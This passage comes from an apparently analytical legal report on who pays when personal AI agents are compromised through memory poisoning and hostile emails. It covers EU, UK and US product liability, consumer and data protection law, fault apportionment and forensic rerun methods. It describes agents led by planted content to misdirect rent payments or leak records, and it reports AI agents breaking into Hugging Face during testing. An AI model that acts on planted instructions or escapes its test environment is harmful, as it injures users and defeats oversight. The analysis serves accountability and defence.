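The user's own fault can reduce what the vendor owes, but the attacker's fault can't. Suppose the user with the false schedule has €20,000 in medical costs and lost wages. The vendor owes the full amount even if the court thinks the attacker deserves nearly all the moral blame. If the user ignored a clear warning about the changed dosing times, and the court puts the user's share at 25%, the vendor owes €15,000. The court can also count the fault of any "person for whom the injured person is responsible", but an agent isn't a person, so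 its susceptibility to deception shouldn't count against its user.

Under Article 15, neither a contract nor national law can limit or exclude this liability towards the victim. Anthropic's European cap would therefore not apply to the €20,000, and the user wouldn't need to show that the cap was unfair. The new directive drops two limits from the 1985 directive, which let countries cap total liability for injuries from identical items and made victims bear the first €500 of property damage.

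The user has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. A belief planted in the agent can stay hidden for months without using up any of that time. A general limit of ten years from the product's release also applies, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

### Which losses count

All of this helps only if the harm is on the list in Article 6. It covers death and personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the "destruction or corruption" of data not used for professional purposes. The four invented cases come out like this:

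| Case | Harm | Claim under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Injury | Yes, including lost income, and pain and suffering where national law allows it |
| Photos | Destroyed data | Yes, for material losses such as recovery costs |
| Medical records | Privacy | No, though data protection law may help |
| Rent | Stolen money | Normally no |

A claim for the lost photos is much stronger in the EU than in the United States, where courts disagree about whether data is property. The award might still be small. A user who can restore the photos from a backup at no cost has no material loss, and compensation for sentimental value depends on national law. The Commission's 2022 proposal, as quoted in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, excluded only data used *exclusively* for professional purposes. The final text drops "exclusively", so data used even partly for work is excluded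 too. According to recital 22, lawmakers wanted to avoid too many lawsuits. A freelancer who keeps client pictures among the family photos could claim for the family photos at most.

Under Recital 24 of the Product Liability Directive, pure economic loss and privacy infringements "should not by themselves trigger liability". Gibson Dunn and other commentators read this as a plain exclusion. On that reading, a European tenant who loses €3,000 in rent because an email compromised their agent recovers nothing under the directive. If the same email had put the tenant in hospital, the vendor would have to pay for that harm in full.

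### Whether a planted belief is corrupted data

The tenant has one argument left. The directive covers corruption of data, and Article 6 entitles the victim to compensation for "all material losses" that result from it. If the attacker corrupted the tenant's data by planting the false account number, the stolen rent might be one of those losses.

The directive's text supports this argument. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government's draft of its new law, gives the EU definition of data as any digital representation of acts, facts or information. A saved account number clearly qualifies. The vendor can't easily argue that the memory is excluded as part of the defective product, because Article 6 excludes damage to the product itself only under property, not under data. The phrase "by themselves" in recital 24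 also suggests that financial loss is recoverable when it follows from a listed kind of damage, as lost wages follow from an injury.

Suppose a defective phone update wipes the only copy of the key to a cryptocurrency wallet holding €3,000. The owner has lost money because software destroyed data, and Article 6 seems to cover that loss. The tenant can argue that the rent case differs only in that someone altered the data instead of destroying it.

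The vendor has good replies. The memory file contained false information, but it was not corrupt in the ordinary sense, since it opened normally and the agent read it correctly. The German draft translates the word as *beschädigt*, or damaged, and few people would call a letter damaged because it contains a lie. The recitals also discuss data loss in terms of deleted files and the cost of recovering them, whereas restoring the landlord's real account number costs nothing.

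If every false entry counted as corruption, the exclusion of pure economic loss would also mean very little, because most fraud that passes through software leaves a false entry somewhere. The tenant would be fully compensated if an attacker stole the €3,000 through a note saved in the agent's memory, but would have no claim if the attacker hijacked the agent and stole the money within a single session, without touching its memory. It is hard to believe that lawmakers intended this distinction.

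The tenant's case is strongest if the agent overwrote the correct account number, because the tenant then lost accurate data and the payment was misdirected as a direct result. It is weaker if the agent only added a new note, and weaker still for a disguised order. Even with an overwritten number, the vendor would probably win. But no court appears to have ruled on the question, and the law-firm commentary that rules out pure economic loss doesn't discuss it. The Court of Justice would ultimately decide it. Vendors would strongly oppose a ruling for the tenant, because it would expose them to uncapped liability for theft without proof of fault.

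### How far member states have got

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft legislation, seven that had taken only first steps, and five with no known public progress, including Spain. The Austrian blogger Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Germany has since passed its law, which the Bundestag adopted on 8 October and the official gazette published on 27 October. Austria's consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but as of 4 December the government had not put a bill before parliament.

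A user in a country that is late to transpose the directive, such as Austria, can't simply cite Article 13 against a vendor, because the Court of Justice has held since *Faccini Dori* (1994) that a directive can't by itself impose duties on a private company. The national court must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. If that isn't enough, the user may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay, though such claims are slow.

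### The AI Liability Directive that never passed

To recover stolen money, the tenant needs a claim based on the vendor's fault, and national laws on such claims differ widely. French tort law doesn't generally treat lost money as a separate category, so a French tenant who proves the vendor was careless can in principle recover the €3,000. German law protects people against financial harm caused by carelessness only in limited circumstances. Neither country's ordinary rules do much to help a claimant find out what happened inside an AI system.

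The Commission tried to fix the last of these problems by making carelessness easier to prove. On 28 September 2022, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it proposed an AI Liability Directive to sit alongside national fault rules. Courts could have ordered AI providers to disclose evidence, and under certain conditions would have presumed that the provider's fault caused the harm. The directive wouldn't have widened the kinds of loss that each country compensates, so it would have helped the French tenant more than the German one.

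In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would drop the proposed AI Liability Directive, citing "No foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, blamed industry lobbying. He also rejected the claim that the AI Act made the directive unnecessary, because the Act aims to prevent harm while the directive would have applied after harm occurred. The Parliament Magazine's *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* argued that businesses would also suffer, since they now face different rules in each country.

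Parliament was divided over the proposed AI liability directive. In May 2025 its consumer committee voted 32 to 15 to reject the text, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. That December, Parliament's legal affairs committee voted against suing the Commission over the withdrawal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

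The subject came up again in autumn 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, insisted at a Dublin summit in October that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents. Parliament debated the subject in full session on 22 October. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed national governments for the proposal's failure and pointed to the AI Act and the new product liability rules as partial substitutes.

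Socialists and Greens want the withdrawn liability law back. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, told Tech Policy Press that fines under the Act punish companies without compensating victims. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and is falling behind American and Chinese developers. Parts of the Act aren't yet in force, and Stanciuc notes that the package Kokalari steered through Parliament delayed a core part of it.

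The new directive already treats an agent that injures its user much like an exploding charger, so the charger comparison is less damaging to the Commission than it sounds. Benifei's point is harder to answer, because neither a fine on the vendor nor the product rules would get the tenant's €3,000 back. Van Sparrentak also wants a law that covers the development and testing of AI. That would fill a gap, since the models that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested and the directive compensates only natural persons. But it wouldn't help someone whose finished, commercially sold agent paid a thief. As of early December, the Commission had not proposed a replacement.

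### Product liability in the United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which Parliament passed to implement the old European directive. The Act defines a product as goods or electricity, and it's unclear whether that includes software supplied without a physical medium. It covers injury and damage of more than £275 to private property, so the tenant's stolen rent falls outside it even if software counts as a product. In 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began a review of the Act, including its treatment of software and AI.

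Unlike Great Britain, Northern Ireland is required by its post-Brexit arrangements to implement the new directive by the same deadline as the member states, as CMS's *Transposition Time* notes. A user in Belfast injured by a compromised agent could then rely on a law that names software as a product, while a user in Liverpool with the same injury would first have to argue that the software counts as goods.

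## Consumer and data protection law

Product liability does not cover the stolen rent in either the United States or the European Union, and many courts would reject a negligence claim for it. Consumer law gives the tenant other claims, based on what the vendor said about the agent and on the quality of the service it sold. Data protection law is more useful to the user whose medical records leaked.

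### Deceptive and unfair practices under US federal law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The unfairness test weighs much the same things as the Hand formula.

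The FTC has used both tests against companies with weak security. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), hackers broke into a hotel group's computers three times and took the card details of more than 619,000 customers. A federal appeals court held that poor security can be an unfair practice even when criminals steal the data.

The deception cases often involve a slogan. GoDaddy, a web hosting company, advertised "award-winning security", but the FTC alleged that it lacked multi-factor authentication and didn't monitor for threats. In June 2026 the agency approved a final order against Illuminate Education, a school software company, over a similar mismatch between what it promised and what it did, according to National Law Review's *When “We Take Security Seriously” Isn’t Enough* (2026).

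The closest precedent for a personal agent is the FTC's case against Illusory Systems, whose Nomad service moved cryptocurrency between blockchains. According to the FTC, the company described the service as "security-first", and hackers stole $186 million through it. Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10-Year Information Security Consent Orders* reports that the proposed order would require the company to be able to quickly pause or limit any system that can take irrevocable actions, such as unrecoverable transfers, "if it exhibits unexpected behavior". A vendor could apply the same rule to an agent that suddenly starts paying new accounts.

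A vendor that calls its agent "secure" without ever testing its memory would be in much the same position as GoDaddy. If it ran sensible tests and one attack still got through, the claim would be easier to defend, since a single theft doesn't prove that the word was misleading. Specific promises are riskier, and "Your agent pays only people you know" would be false in the rent case. Calling a service "private" can also mislead. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside reviewers read millions of supposedly private chats (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

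A vendor can also deceive users by omission, for example by advertising automatic bill payments without mentioning that a stranger's email could change the payee. The vendor would probably argue that it disclosed the risk of prompt injection somewhere. But the lawyer DiResta (2026) explains in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the FTC, in a policy statement proposed in July 2026, said companies can't bury such disclosures in their terms of service. The statement mainly concerns companies that secretly steer their systems' answers, so it applies here only by analogy. In it, the FTC also accepts that wrong outputs alone aren't deceptive, though misrepresenting how likely they are can be.

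The vendor could argue that people already distrust agents with money. Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* describes a survey of more than 4,000 American adults in which roughly one in three said they would accept an agent moving money between their accounts to avoid a fee. But the people who subscribe to a bill-paying agent probably come mostly from that third, and the advertising is aimed at them.

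An unfairness case looks plausible because the tenant couldn't see the planted belief and a check on new payees costs little, but the current FTC is cautious about such cases. In December 2025 it cancelled its own order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, because the possibility of misuse didn't make the tool unlawful. In memory poisoning, by contrast, the victim is the vendor's own customer, and the vendor's design let the attacker in. But Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* reports that Andrew Ferguson, now the agency's chair, argued in the Rytr case that unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury. No consumer loss from memory poisoning has been documented, so this would be a difficult first case.

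### Who gets the money

The tenant can't sue under Section 5, because only the FTC can enforce it. The FTC also has trouble getting money for victims. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the FTC's practice of going straight to federal court for refunds. For an ordinary Section 5 violation, the FTC must now win a final order in its own administrative proceeding and then file a second action in court, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes. There it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, which is hard to prove when the conduct is designing an agent's memory badly.

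Settlements avoid these steps but may not pay much. Nomad's users lost about $100 million even after the company recovered some of the money, according to National Law Review. The proposed order would return about $37.5 million from the recovered assets, according to Hudson Cook's *FTC Settlement Requires Tech Company to Return Millions Stolen by Hackers*. The thief in the rent case emptied the account the same day, so a similar order would give the tenant nothing.

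The FTC is investigating AI companies over agents that escaped from tests. On 14 October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The request for marketing documents suggests that the agency is considering deception claims. No public FTC action concerns an agent that a criminal turned against its user.

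Ferguson, criticising companies that blame their agents, has said that nobody would ask what to do about a tool that did what it was told. In the rent case, though, the tenant told the tool to pay, so a vendor could quote the remark in its own defence.

### State statutes that pay individuals

Every state has its own consumer protection statute, and most let victims sue. If the tenant proves that a misleading security claim caused the $3,000 loss, the amount she could recover would vary greatly by state.

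| State | What the tenant could recover |
|---|---|
| New Jersey | $9,000, because the court must triple the loss |
| Massachusetts | $3,000, or $6,000 to $9,000 if the vendor broke the law wilfully or knowingly |
| Texas | $3,000, or up to $9,000 if the vendor acted knowingly |
| California, Unfair Competition Law | Some or all of the subscription fees |
| California, Consumers Legal Remedies Act | $3,000, and possibly punitive damages |

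A user can recover little under California's Unfair Competition Law because a court can order the vendor to return only money that the vendor obtained and in which the user had an interest. A vendor does not obtain rent money that a thief steals from the user. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act allows ordinary damages and voids any waiver of its protections, but it covers only goods and services, and some courts have held that software is neither. An agent that the vendor runs every day for a monthly fee looks more like a service than a downloaded program does.

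Connecting the loss to the vendor's security statement is difficult because few people read a security page before linking their bank account. A tenant has a much better case if they read the page and can say that they would otherwise have kept the account separate. New Jersey requires a causal link but not proof that the buyer relied on the statement. Any valid arbitration clause still applies to these claims, and the vendor may argue that its choice of California law rules out New Jersey's automatic tripling of damages.

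The user with the leaked medical records has a separate claim in California. The state's privacy statute sets damages of $107 to $799 per incident, or the actual loss if greater, when a company exposes certain unencrypted personal data, including medical information, by failing to take reasonable security measures. The statute applies only to businesses above certain thresholds. The vendor will say that the user authorised the disclosure by telling the agent to send the records, but the user can reply that they authorised disclosure only to their clinic. A federal rule may also require the vendor to notify the user of the breach if the agent counts as a personal health record service. The FTC withdrew its 2021 statement on that rule in September 2026, but a binding 2024 update still covers health apps, according to CyberScoop's *FTC rescinds policy statement requiring health apps to notify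 customers*.

State officials have been more active than the FTC. Eight attorneys general, including those of Arizona and Kansas, sued OpenAI on 14 October, accusing it of misleading users about its chatbot's safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A wider coalition warned the company that its agents' attack on Hugging Face may have broken consumer protection and privacy statutes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In a November suit over that attack, the California Attorney General also claims deception, alleging that OpenAI repeatedly assured users it had appropriate safeguards while breaking its own internal policies.

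Four days before California sued, four advocacy groups filed their own case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for a court order but no damages. None of these suits concerns memory poisoning. Any civil penalties California wins will go to public funds, so the tenant would benefit only indirectly, from better security or evidence that comes out in court.

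### The agent as a digital service in the European Union

The Digital Content Directive of 2019 gives European consumers a claim that doesn't depend on advertising. It requires a digital service to match its contract and to have the qualities, including security, that are normal for services of its type and that consumers can reasonably expect. The vendor must supply security updates for as long as a continuous service lasts. The vendor can fall below the usual standard only if it tells the user about the particular shortcoming and the user expressly and separately accepts it, so a general warning in the terms isn't enough.

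The directive covers free plans if the vendor uses the consumer's personal data for more than running the service or meeting legal duties. It generally excludes free open-source software, so someone who downloads OpenClaw has no claim against its foundation.

With a continuous service, the vendor has to prove that the agent met the standard during the contract. Neither the vendor nor the tenant has to show whether the vendor was careful. The vendor's best argument is that the agent was "normal" for its type. If every competing agent saves bank details from unverified mail, doing so may be normal, even if consumers would be surprised to learn of it. That argument gets weaker each time a competitor adds a check on new payees.

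The directive's own remedies are modest. The vendor must first fix the agent free of charge and within a reasonable time. If it fails, or if the problem is serious enough, the user can get a price reduction or end the contract. On a €20-a-month plan, a tenant whose agent was worth half its price for two months would get €20 back. If the tenant ended the contract, the vendor would refund the payments for the defective period.

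Compensation for the rent depends on national law. The Commission's 2015 proposal included a right to damages, limited to economic damage to the consumer's "digital environment", meaning hardware and other digital content. Lawmakers dropped this right and left damages to the member states, which already had their own rules.

Under German contract law, a vendor that supplies a defective digital service owes damages, which can include lost money, unless it proves that it wasn't at fault. A German tenant could therefore claim the full €3,000, less any reduction for the tenant's own carelessness, but would struggle to recover purely financial loss in tort. The contract claim is probably the most promising claim against a vendor for stolen rent anywhere in the EU, provided that the contract contains no enforceable cap on liability.

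### Digital content in the United Kingdom

The Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives similar rights to people who pay for digital content. The content must be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described. The consumer can ask for a repair or replacement and then for a price reduction of up to the full price. The Act also preserves ordinary contract damages, so a tenant who proves that the agent didn't meet these standards could claim £3,000 in stolen rent as a foreseeable loss. If a court classes the agent as a service instead, the tenant must show that the vendor didn't use reasonable care and skill. The rights for digital content don't generally cover free plans, since the Act, unlike the directive, doesn't treat personal data as payment.

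Section 46 helps the user who lost the family photos. If digital content supplied under a contract damages a consumer's device or other digital content, and reasonable care would have prevented the damage, the supplier must repair it or pay compensation. This applies to free plans too. The vendor might have to pay for a recovery service, but the Act sets no amount of compensation for a lost photo. The vendor could also argue that the photos are not digital content, which the Act defines as data "produced and supplied in digital form", because nobody supplied the user with photos they took themselves. The tenant gains little from this section because the planted account number damaged no file in the usual sense.

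### Security duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

None of these statutes specifies how a vendor should build a secure agent. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) comes closer. It covers software and hardware that can connect to a device or network, and any remote processing by the manufacturer that the product needs for one of its functions. A phone app whose agent runs on the vendor's servers seems to qualify. An agent that people use only through a website probably doesn't, because its remote processing doesn't support a separate product. The foundation behind OpenClaw might count as an "open-source software steward", which has lighter duties than a manufacturer.

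The main duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, handle new ones throughout a support period and, where the risk assessment shows it is needed, protect stored data against "any manipulation or modification not authorised by the user". Memory poisoning fits that description fairly well. Most of these duties will not apply to an agent put on the market before the start date unless the vendor substantially modifies it after that date.

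The reporting duty, in force since 11 September 2026, also covers older products. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning to a national computer security team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also inform affected users. The duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a real system without the owner's permission, so a researcher's demonstration wouldn't count. The theft of the rent would count if the agent's weak memory is a vulnerability and not just the way language models work, which vendors may well dispute.

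The Act doesn't itself entitle the tenant to compensation, but a breach of it could strengthen other claims. It could trigger the presumption of defect for the user injured by the false medicine schedule, and it would be good evidence that a service lacked the security consumers can expect. In Germany, someone who breaks a statute meant to protect individuals can owe damages for purely financial loss, although no court appears to have decided whether this Act is such a statute. The reporting duty can also help show when the vendor knew of an attack. If the vendor knew on 1 November that attackers were planting bank details and the tenant's agent paid the thief on the 24th, the vendor will find it hard to explain why it sent no warning before the payment.

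### Compensation for the leaked medical records

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk, and it treats health data as especially sensitive. Article 82 entitles people to compensation for financial and non-material damage, such as distress. The vendor probably owes these duties even though the user asked the agent to send the records, because the vendor decides how the agent's memory stores and protects them.

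The Court of Justice set out the main rules on liability for hacking in December 2023, after attackers published data from Bulgaria's tax agency on more than six million people. A successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but the organisation holding the data has to prove that its security was adequate. It can't escape liability merely because a criminal caused the harm. Well-founded fear that someone will misuse the data can count as damage.

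The user still has to prove that damage. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), shop staff handed a customer's paperwork to the wrong person and got it back within about half an hour. The court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse doesn't justify compensation. In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), a bank sent a message about a job applicant's salary negotiations to someone who knew him. The court accepted that worry or annoyance can qualify as damage if the person shows that they felt it and that the breach caused it. A user whose records went to an attacker is in a stronger position than either claimant, because the attacker wanted the records and won't give them back.

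Awards tend to be small. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for Facebook users who had only lost control of data such as their phone numbers. In 2023 an Irish court awarded €2,000 to a factory worker whose managers had shown colleagues video footage of him. A user whose medical records reach a criminal should receive more than one who lost control of a phone number, so a few hundred to a few thousand euros seems a reasonable guess. Compensation for any proven financial loss, such as the cost of identity fraud, would be added to that.

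The UK has kept almost the same right. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), a pensions administrator had posted police officers' benefit statements to out-of-date addresses. The Court of Appeal held that distress doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness, but that fears of misuse must be well founded.

The tenant might also be able to claim under Article 82 of the GDPR. The GDPR's definition of a data breach includes unlawful alteration of personal data, and the Court of Justice reads "personal data" broadly enough that a note about where the tenant sends the rent could qualify. Unlike the product liability rules, Article 82 doesn't exclude pure economic loss. If the agent overwrote the landlord's real account number because its memory was badly protected, the stolen €3,000 looks like financial damage from that failure. The vendor can answer that data protection law is meant to protect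 information about people, not their payments, and that the thief only added a false entry. No court appears to have ruled on this use of the GDPR. A tenant with a good contract claim wouldn't need it, but it could help against a company the tenant has no contract with, such as the maker of an add-on that handled the mail.

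## Dividing and proving responsibility among several suppliers

The tenant might sue several companies, including the maker of the add-on that handles mail, and each can blame the others. Suppose the add-on is a connector from a small software company. The mail provider marks the false email as probably forged, but the connector drops that mark when it passes the text to the agent. The agent saves the new bank details, and the tenant has turned off confirmations for new payees.

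### Who controls each part

| Party | What it controls | Its possible failure in the rent case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How well the model resists hostile text | The model accepted a stranger's claim as fact |
| Vendor | Memory, permissions and confirmations | The memory kept no record of the source, and the agent could pay a new account unasked |
| Add-on maker | The code that fetches the mail | The connector dropped the forgery warning |
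| Host | The computers, software versions and logs | It kept running an old version after a fix came out |
| User | Connected accounts and settings | The tenant turned off confirmations |

The host is whoever runs the agent's software, often the vendor itself or a cloud company it pays.

The model developer is the supplier furthest removed from the user's loss. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an article on the EU's AI Act, argues that developers can't fully anticipate risks that arise only when their model is built into a particular agent with particular tools. A developer may sell the same model for writing poems and for paying bills. The agent's vendor, however, knows that a stranger's email can affect the user's bank account, because it connected the agent to both the email and the account.

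Other parties lack information too. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that users understand best what they will use an AI system for, but may not know about weaknesses that arose earlier in the supply chain. The connector's maker will say nobody told it that the agent would take bank details from emails, and the vendor will say it never received the forgery warning. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes add-ons that each pass a safety review and cause harm only in combination. That is a weak excuse for the maker or the vendor, because either company alone could have made the theft much less likely.

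The connector's maker has a better excuse if it followed the vendor's specification and the specification had no place for forgery warnings. Under the European Union's product liability directive, which covers cases such as the medicine injury, a component maker is not liable if the defect comes from the finished product's design or from its manufacturer's instructions.

### Who pays when one company can't

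Suppose a court assigns 60% of the responsibility to the vendor, 30% to the connector's maker and 10% to the tenant, and the connector's maker is insolvent. Suppose also that the law allows recovery of the stolen $3,000 and that no liability cap applies.

Under joint and several liability, the tenant can claim the whole award from the vendor, and the vendor must then seek a contribution from the connector's maker. Under several liability, each company owes only its own share, so the tenant loses whatever the insolvent company should have paid. American states use many mixtures of the two, and the American Law Institute (2000) sets out five versions.

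| Rule | Tenant collects | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | $2,700 | The vendor owes everything except the tenant's 10% |
| Joint and several, with reallocation | $2,571 | The vendor and tenant split the missing $900 six to one |
| Joint and several above a threshold, here 50% | $2,700 | The vendor's 60% is above the threshold |
| Joint and several for economic loss only | $2,700 | Stolen money is an economic loss |
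| Several | $1,800 | The vendor owes only its 60% |

Under a threshold rule, a small change in the percentages of fault can greatly change how much the injured person collects. In Montana, according to Leesfield's *Survey by State of Apportionment of Fault in Inadequate Security Cases*, a defendant that is 50% or less at fault normally owes only its own share. If the court shifted ten percentage points of fault from the vendor to the connector's maker, the tenant would collect $1,500 instead of $2,700, so the vendor has a strong reason to blame a company that can't pay.

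The vendor has an even stronger reason to blame the thief, whom the 60/30/10 split leaves out. Bublick (2003), in *The End Game of Tort Reform*, found that most American courts refused to divide fault by percentage between a deliberate criminal and a careless company, but that a growing minority allowed it. An Arizona court let a bar reduce its share by blaming an unidentified attacker. If a jury assigned the thief 80% of the fault and divided the rest in the same proportions as before, the vendor's share would fall to 12%, and it would owe $360 in a state with several liability.

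Bublick argues that such comparisons can in effect cancel the duty to protect people from crime. In *Brandon v. County of Richardson*, a Nebraska sheriff's office made no effort to protect a rape victim, whom the attackers then murdered. The trial court assigned 85% of an $80,000 award for non-economic loss to the murderers, which left the county owing about $17,000 in total. The state's Supreme Court reversed that division. The American Law Institute recommends that a defendant who fails to guard against the specific risk of a crime also owe the criminal's share. Under that rule, the vendor would owe $2,760, slightly more than before, because counting the thief reduces the tenant's own share to 2%.

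Under English law, each company that shares responsibility for damage is liable for all of it, so an English tenant would collect 90% of the loss. In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic loss, but each owes only its own share of non-economic loss, such as pain and suffering. The user injured by the false medicine schedule could do better there with a product liability claim. A 2020 chart by the law firm White and Williams cites a ruling that makes all companies in one product's chain of distribution jointly liable for both kinds of loss, though a later court noted disagreement about this.

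### Recovering money from the other companies

A vendor that has paid the tenant $2,700 can seek contribution from the connector's maker. Courts usually divide contribution equally or by fault, according to a FindLaw reference article. If the maker were solvent, it would owe the vendor $1,350 under an equal division or $900 under a division by fault.

The tenant could also sue the connector's maker first, since they have no contract and probably no liability cap. The maker might then struggle to recover the vendor's share. Under a 1978 English statute, a company never has to contribute more than it would have owed the victim directly, so a valid cap in the vendor's terms would also limit the maker's claim against the vendor.

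Contracts between the companies can change how they divide the loss. A vendor with enough bargaining power might require the connector's maker to indemnify it for all losses from the maker's code, and so recover $2,700 instead of $900. A start-up that rents a model from a large developer is more likely to give such an indemnity than to receive one. The indemnity doesn't limit what the tenant can claim, and it is worth little if the company that gave it is insolvent. EU product liability law lets a vendor agree not to pursue a small software maker for a defective component.

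*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests borrowing from Superfund, the American law on cleaning up polluted sites. As the paper describes it, each contributor pays its share and must prove any claim that it owes less. American courts have often gone further and held one polluter liable for the entire cleanup unless it could show a reasonable basis for dividing the harm. Either version would help the tenant, who has no way of knowing how a connector and a memory system interact.

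### When the user assembles the agent

If the tenant downloaded OpenClaw, connected it to a commercial model and ran it at home, there may be no vendor. The foundation behind OpenClaw is an American non-profit and describes the agent as software that runs on the user's machine and "answers to you and you alone". OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, wrote on the blog steipete that OpenAI sponsors the project, but sponsoring software doesn't make a company its supplier. The model's developer sold the tenant access to the model but had no control over OpenClaw's memory files.

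The foundation does choose the default settings. Its *Security trust model* advises users to assume that attackers can manipulate the model and to limit the damage this could cause. Yet by default the agent can run commands on the user's computer without asking for approval, which the foundation says is intentional. The foundation also takes no action on reports of prompt injection unless they show a bypass of another security control, so it might well take no action on a report of the rent attack. The tenant could use these policies as evidence that the foundation knew about the danger, and the foundation could reply that it gave a frank warning and charged nothing.

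A court might then treat the tenant as the designer of the system. If it added the vendor's 60% share of fault to the tenant's 10%, a solvent connector maker would owe $900 in a state that lets victims recover however large their share of fault, and nothing in a state that bars recovery above a set share. Many add-on makers would be no easier to collect from than the thief. Hu and colleagues cite research in which more than 90% of popular add-ons in OpenClaw's marketplace failed a security review.

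The position changes if a company runs OpenClaw for its customers. Kilo, a software company, sells a hosted version called KiloClaw, according to its *OpenClaw founder to OpenAI...now what?*. Kilo supplies the agent under its own name and can set the defaults, update the software and keep logs. Even though others wrote most of the code, Kilo therefore looks like a vendor, unlike a cloud company that only rents customers an empty server.

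### Proving what the agent remembered

The percentages matter only if the tenant can prove what happened. The tenant has to show that the false details were in the agent's memory before the payment, that they came from the email, and that they caused the agent to pay the thief.

Dated copies of the memory would settle the first point. *MemoryDojo* compares the memory before and after the attack session to identify every entry the session created or changed. It also tracks how false content spreads afterwards. An agent that pays the thief may save a new note that it paid the landlord at that account, which looks like a record of an ordinary payment. If the agent later drops the original entry, a copy of the memory from the day of the lawsuit could make the false account number look like the agent's own work.

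Proving the second point requires a record of each write to the memory, showing when it happened and which message it came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, describes poisoned memory as a failure of provenance, the history of where information came from. Without that record, the vendor can suggest that the tenant typed the wrong number.

For the third point, an expert can rerun the payment without the suspect entry. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, score each memory this way:

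influence = harm in the original run − harm in a rerun without that memory

Harm is 1 if the agent pays the thief and 0 if it doesn't. If removing the entry with the false details makes the agent pay the right landlord, that entry scores 1. An entry about the tenant's favourite restaurant scores 0. Judging the entries by reading them is less reliable. *DriftGuard* (2026) gives an example in which one memory looks suspicious but is harmless, while another looks ordinary but contains a criminal's payment address. Only removing the second changes the outcome. The expert has to rerun the agent separately for each memory it retrieved.

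Tan and colleagues combined this score with another that flags entries inconsistent with the rest of the memory, deleted the highest-ranked entries, and repeated the attacks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o model, the attacks' success rate fell from 83.3% to zero in a shopping task and from 70% to zero in a question-answering task. With the rerun score alone, the rates fell only to 48.3% and 32%. The full method failed when false entries made up about a quarter of the memory, because those left after the deletion could still cause the same harm.

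One email is unlikely to fill a quarter of the whole memory of a tenant's agent, but the false number could easily appear in most of the entries about the landlord. Removing any single entry would then change nothing, so under a literal test of factual causation, none of them would count as a cause of the payment. American courts have long faced a similar problem when two fires merge and either alone would have burned down the house, and they usually treat both as causes. The expert can avoid the problem by removing all the entries with the false number together.

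A rerun also needs the same model and tools, which the vendor may have replaced. Agents don't act the same way every time, so one rerun proves little. If the agent paid the thief in 18 of 20 runs with the false details and in none of 20 without them, the tenant would have strong evidence that the false details caused the payment.

### Getting the records before they disappear

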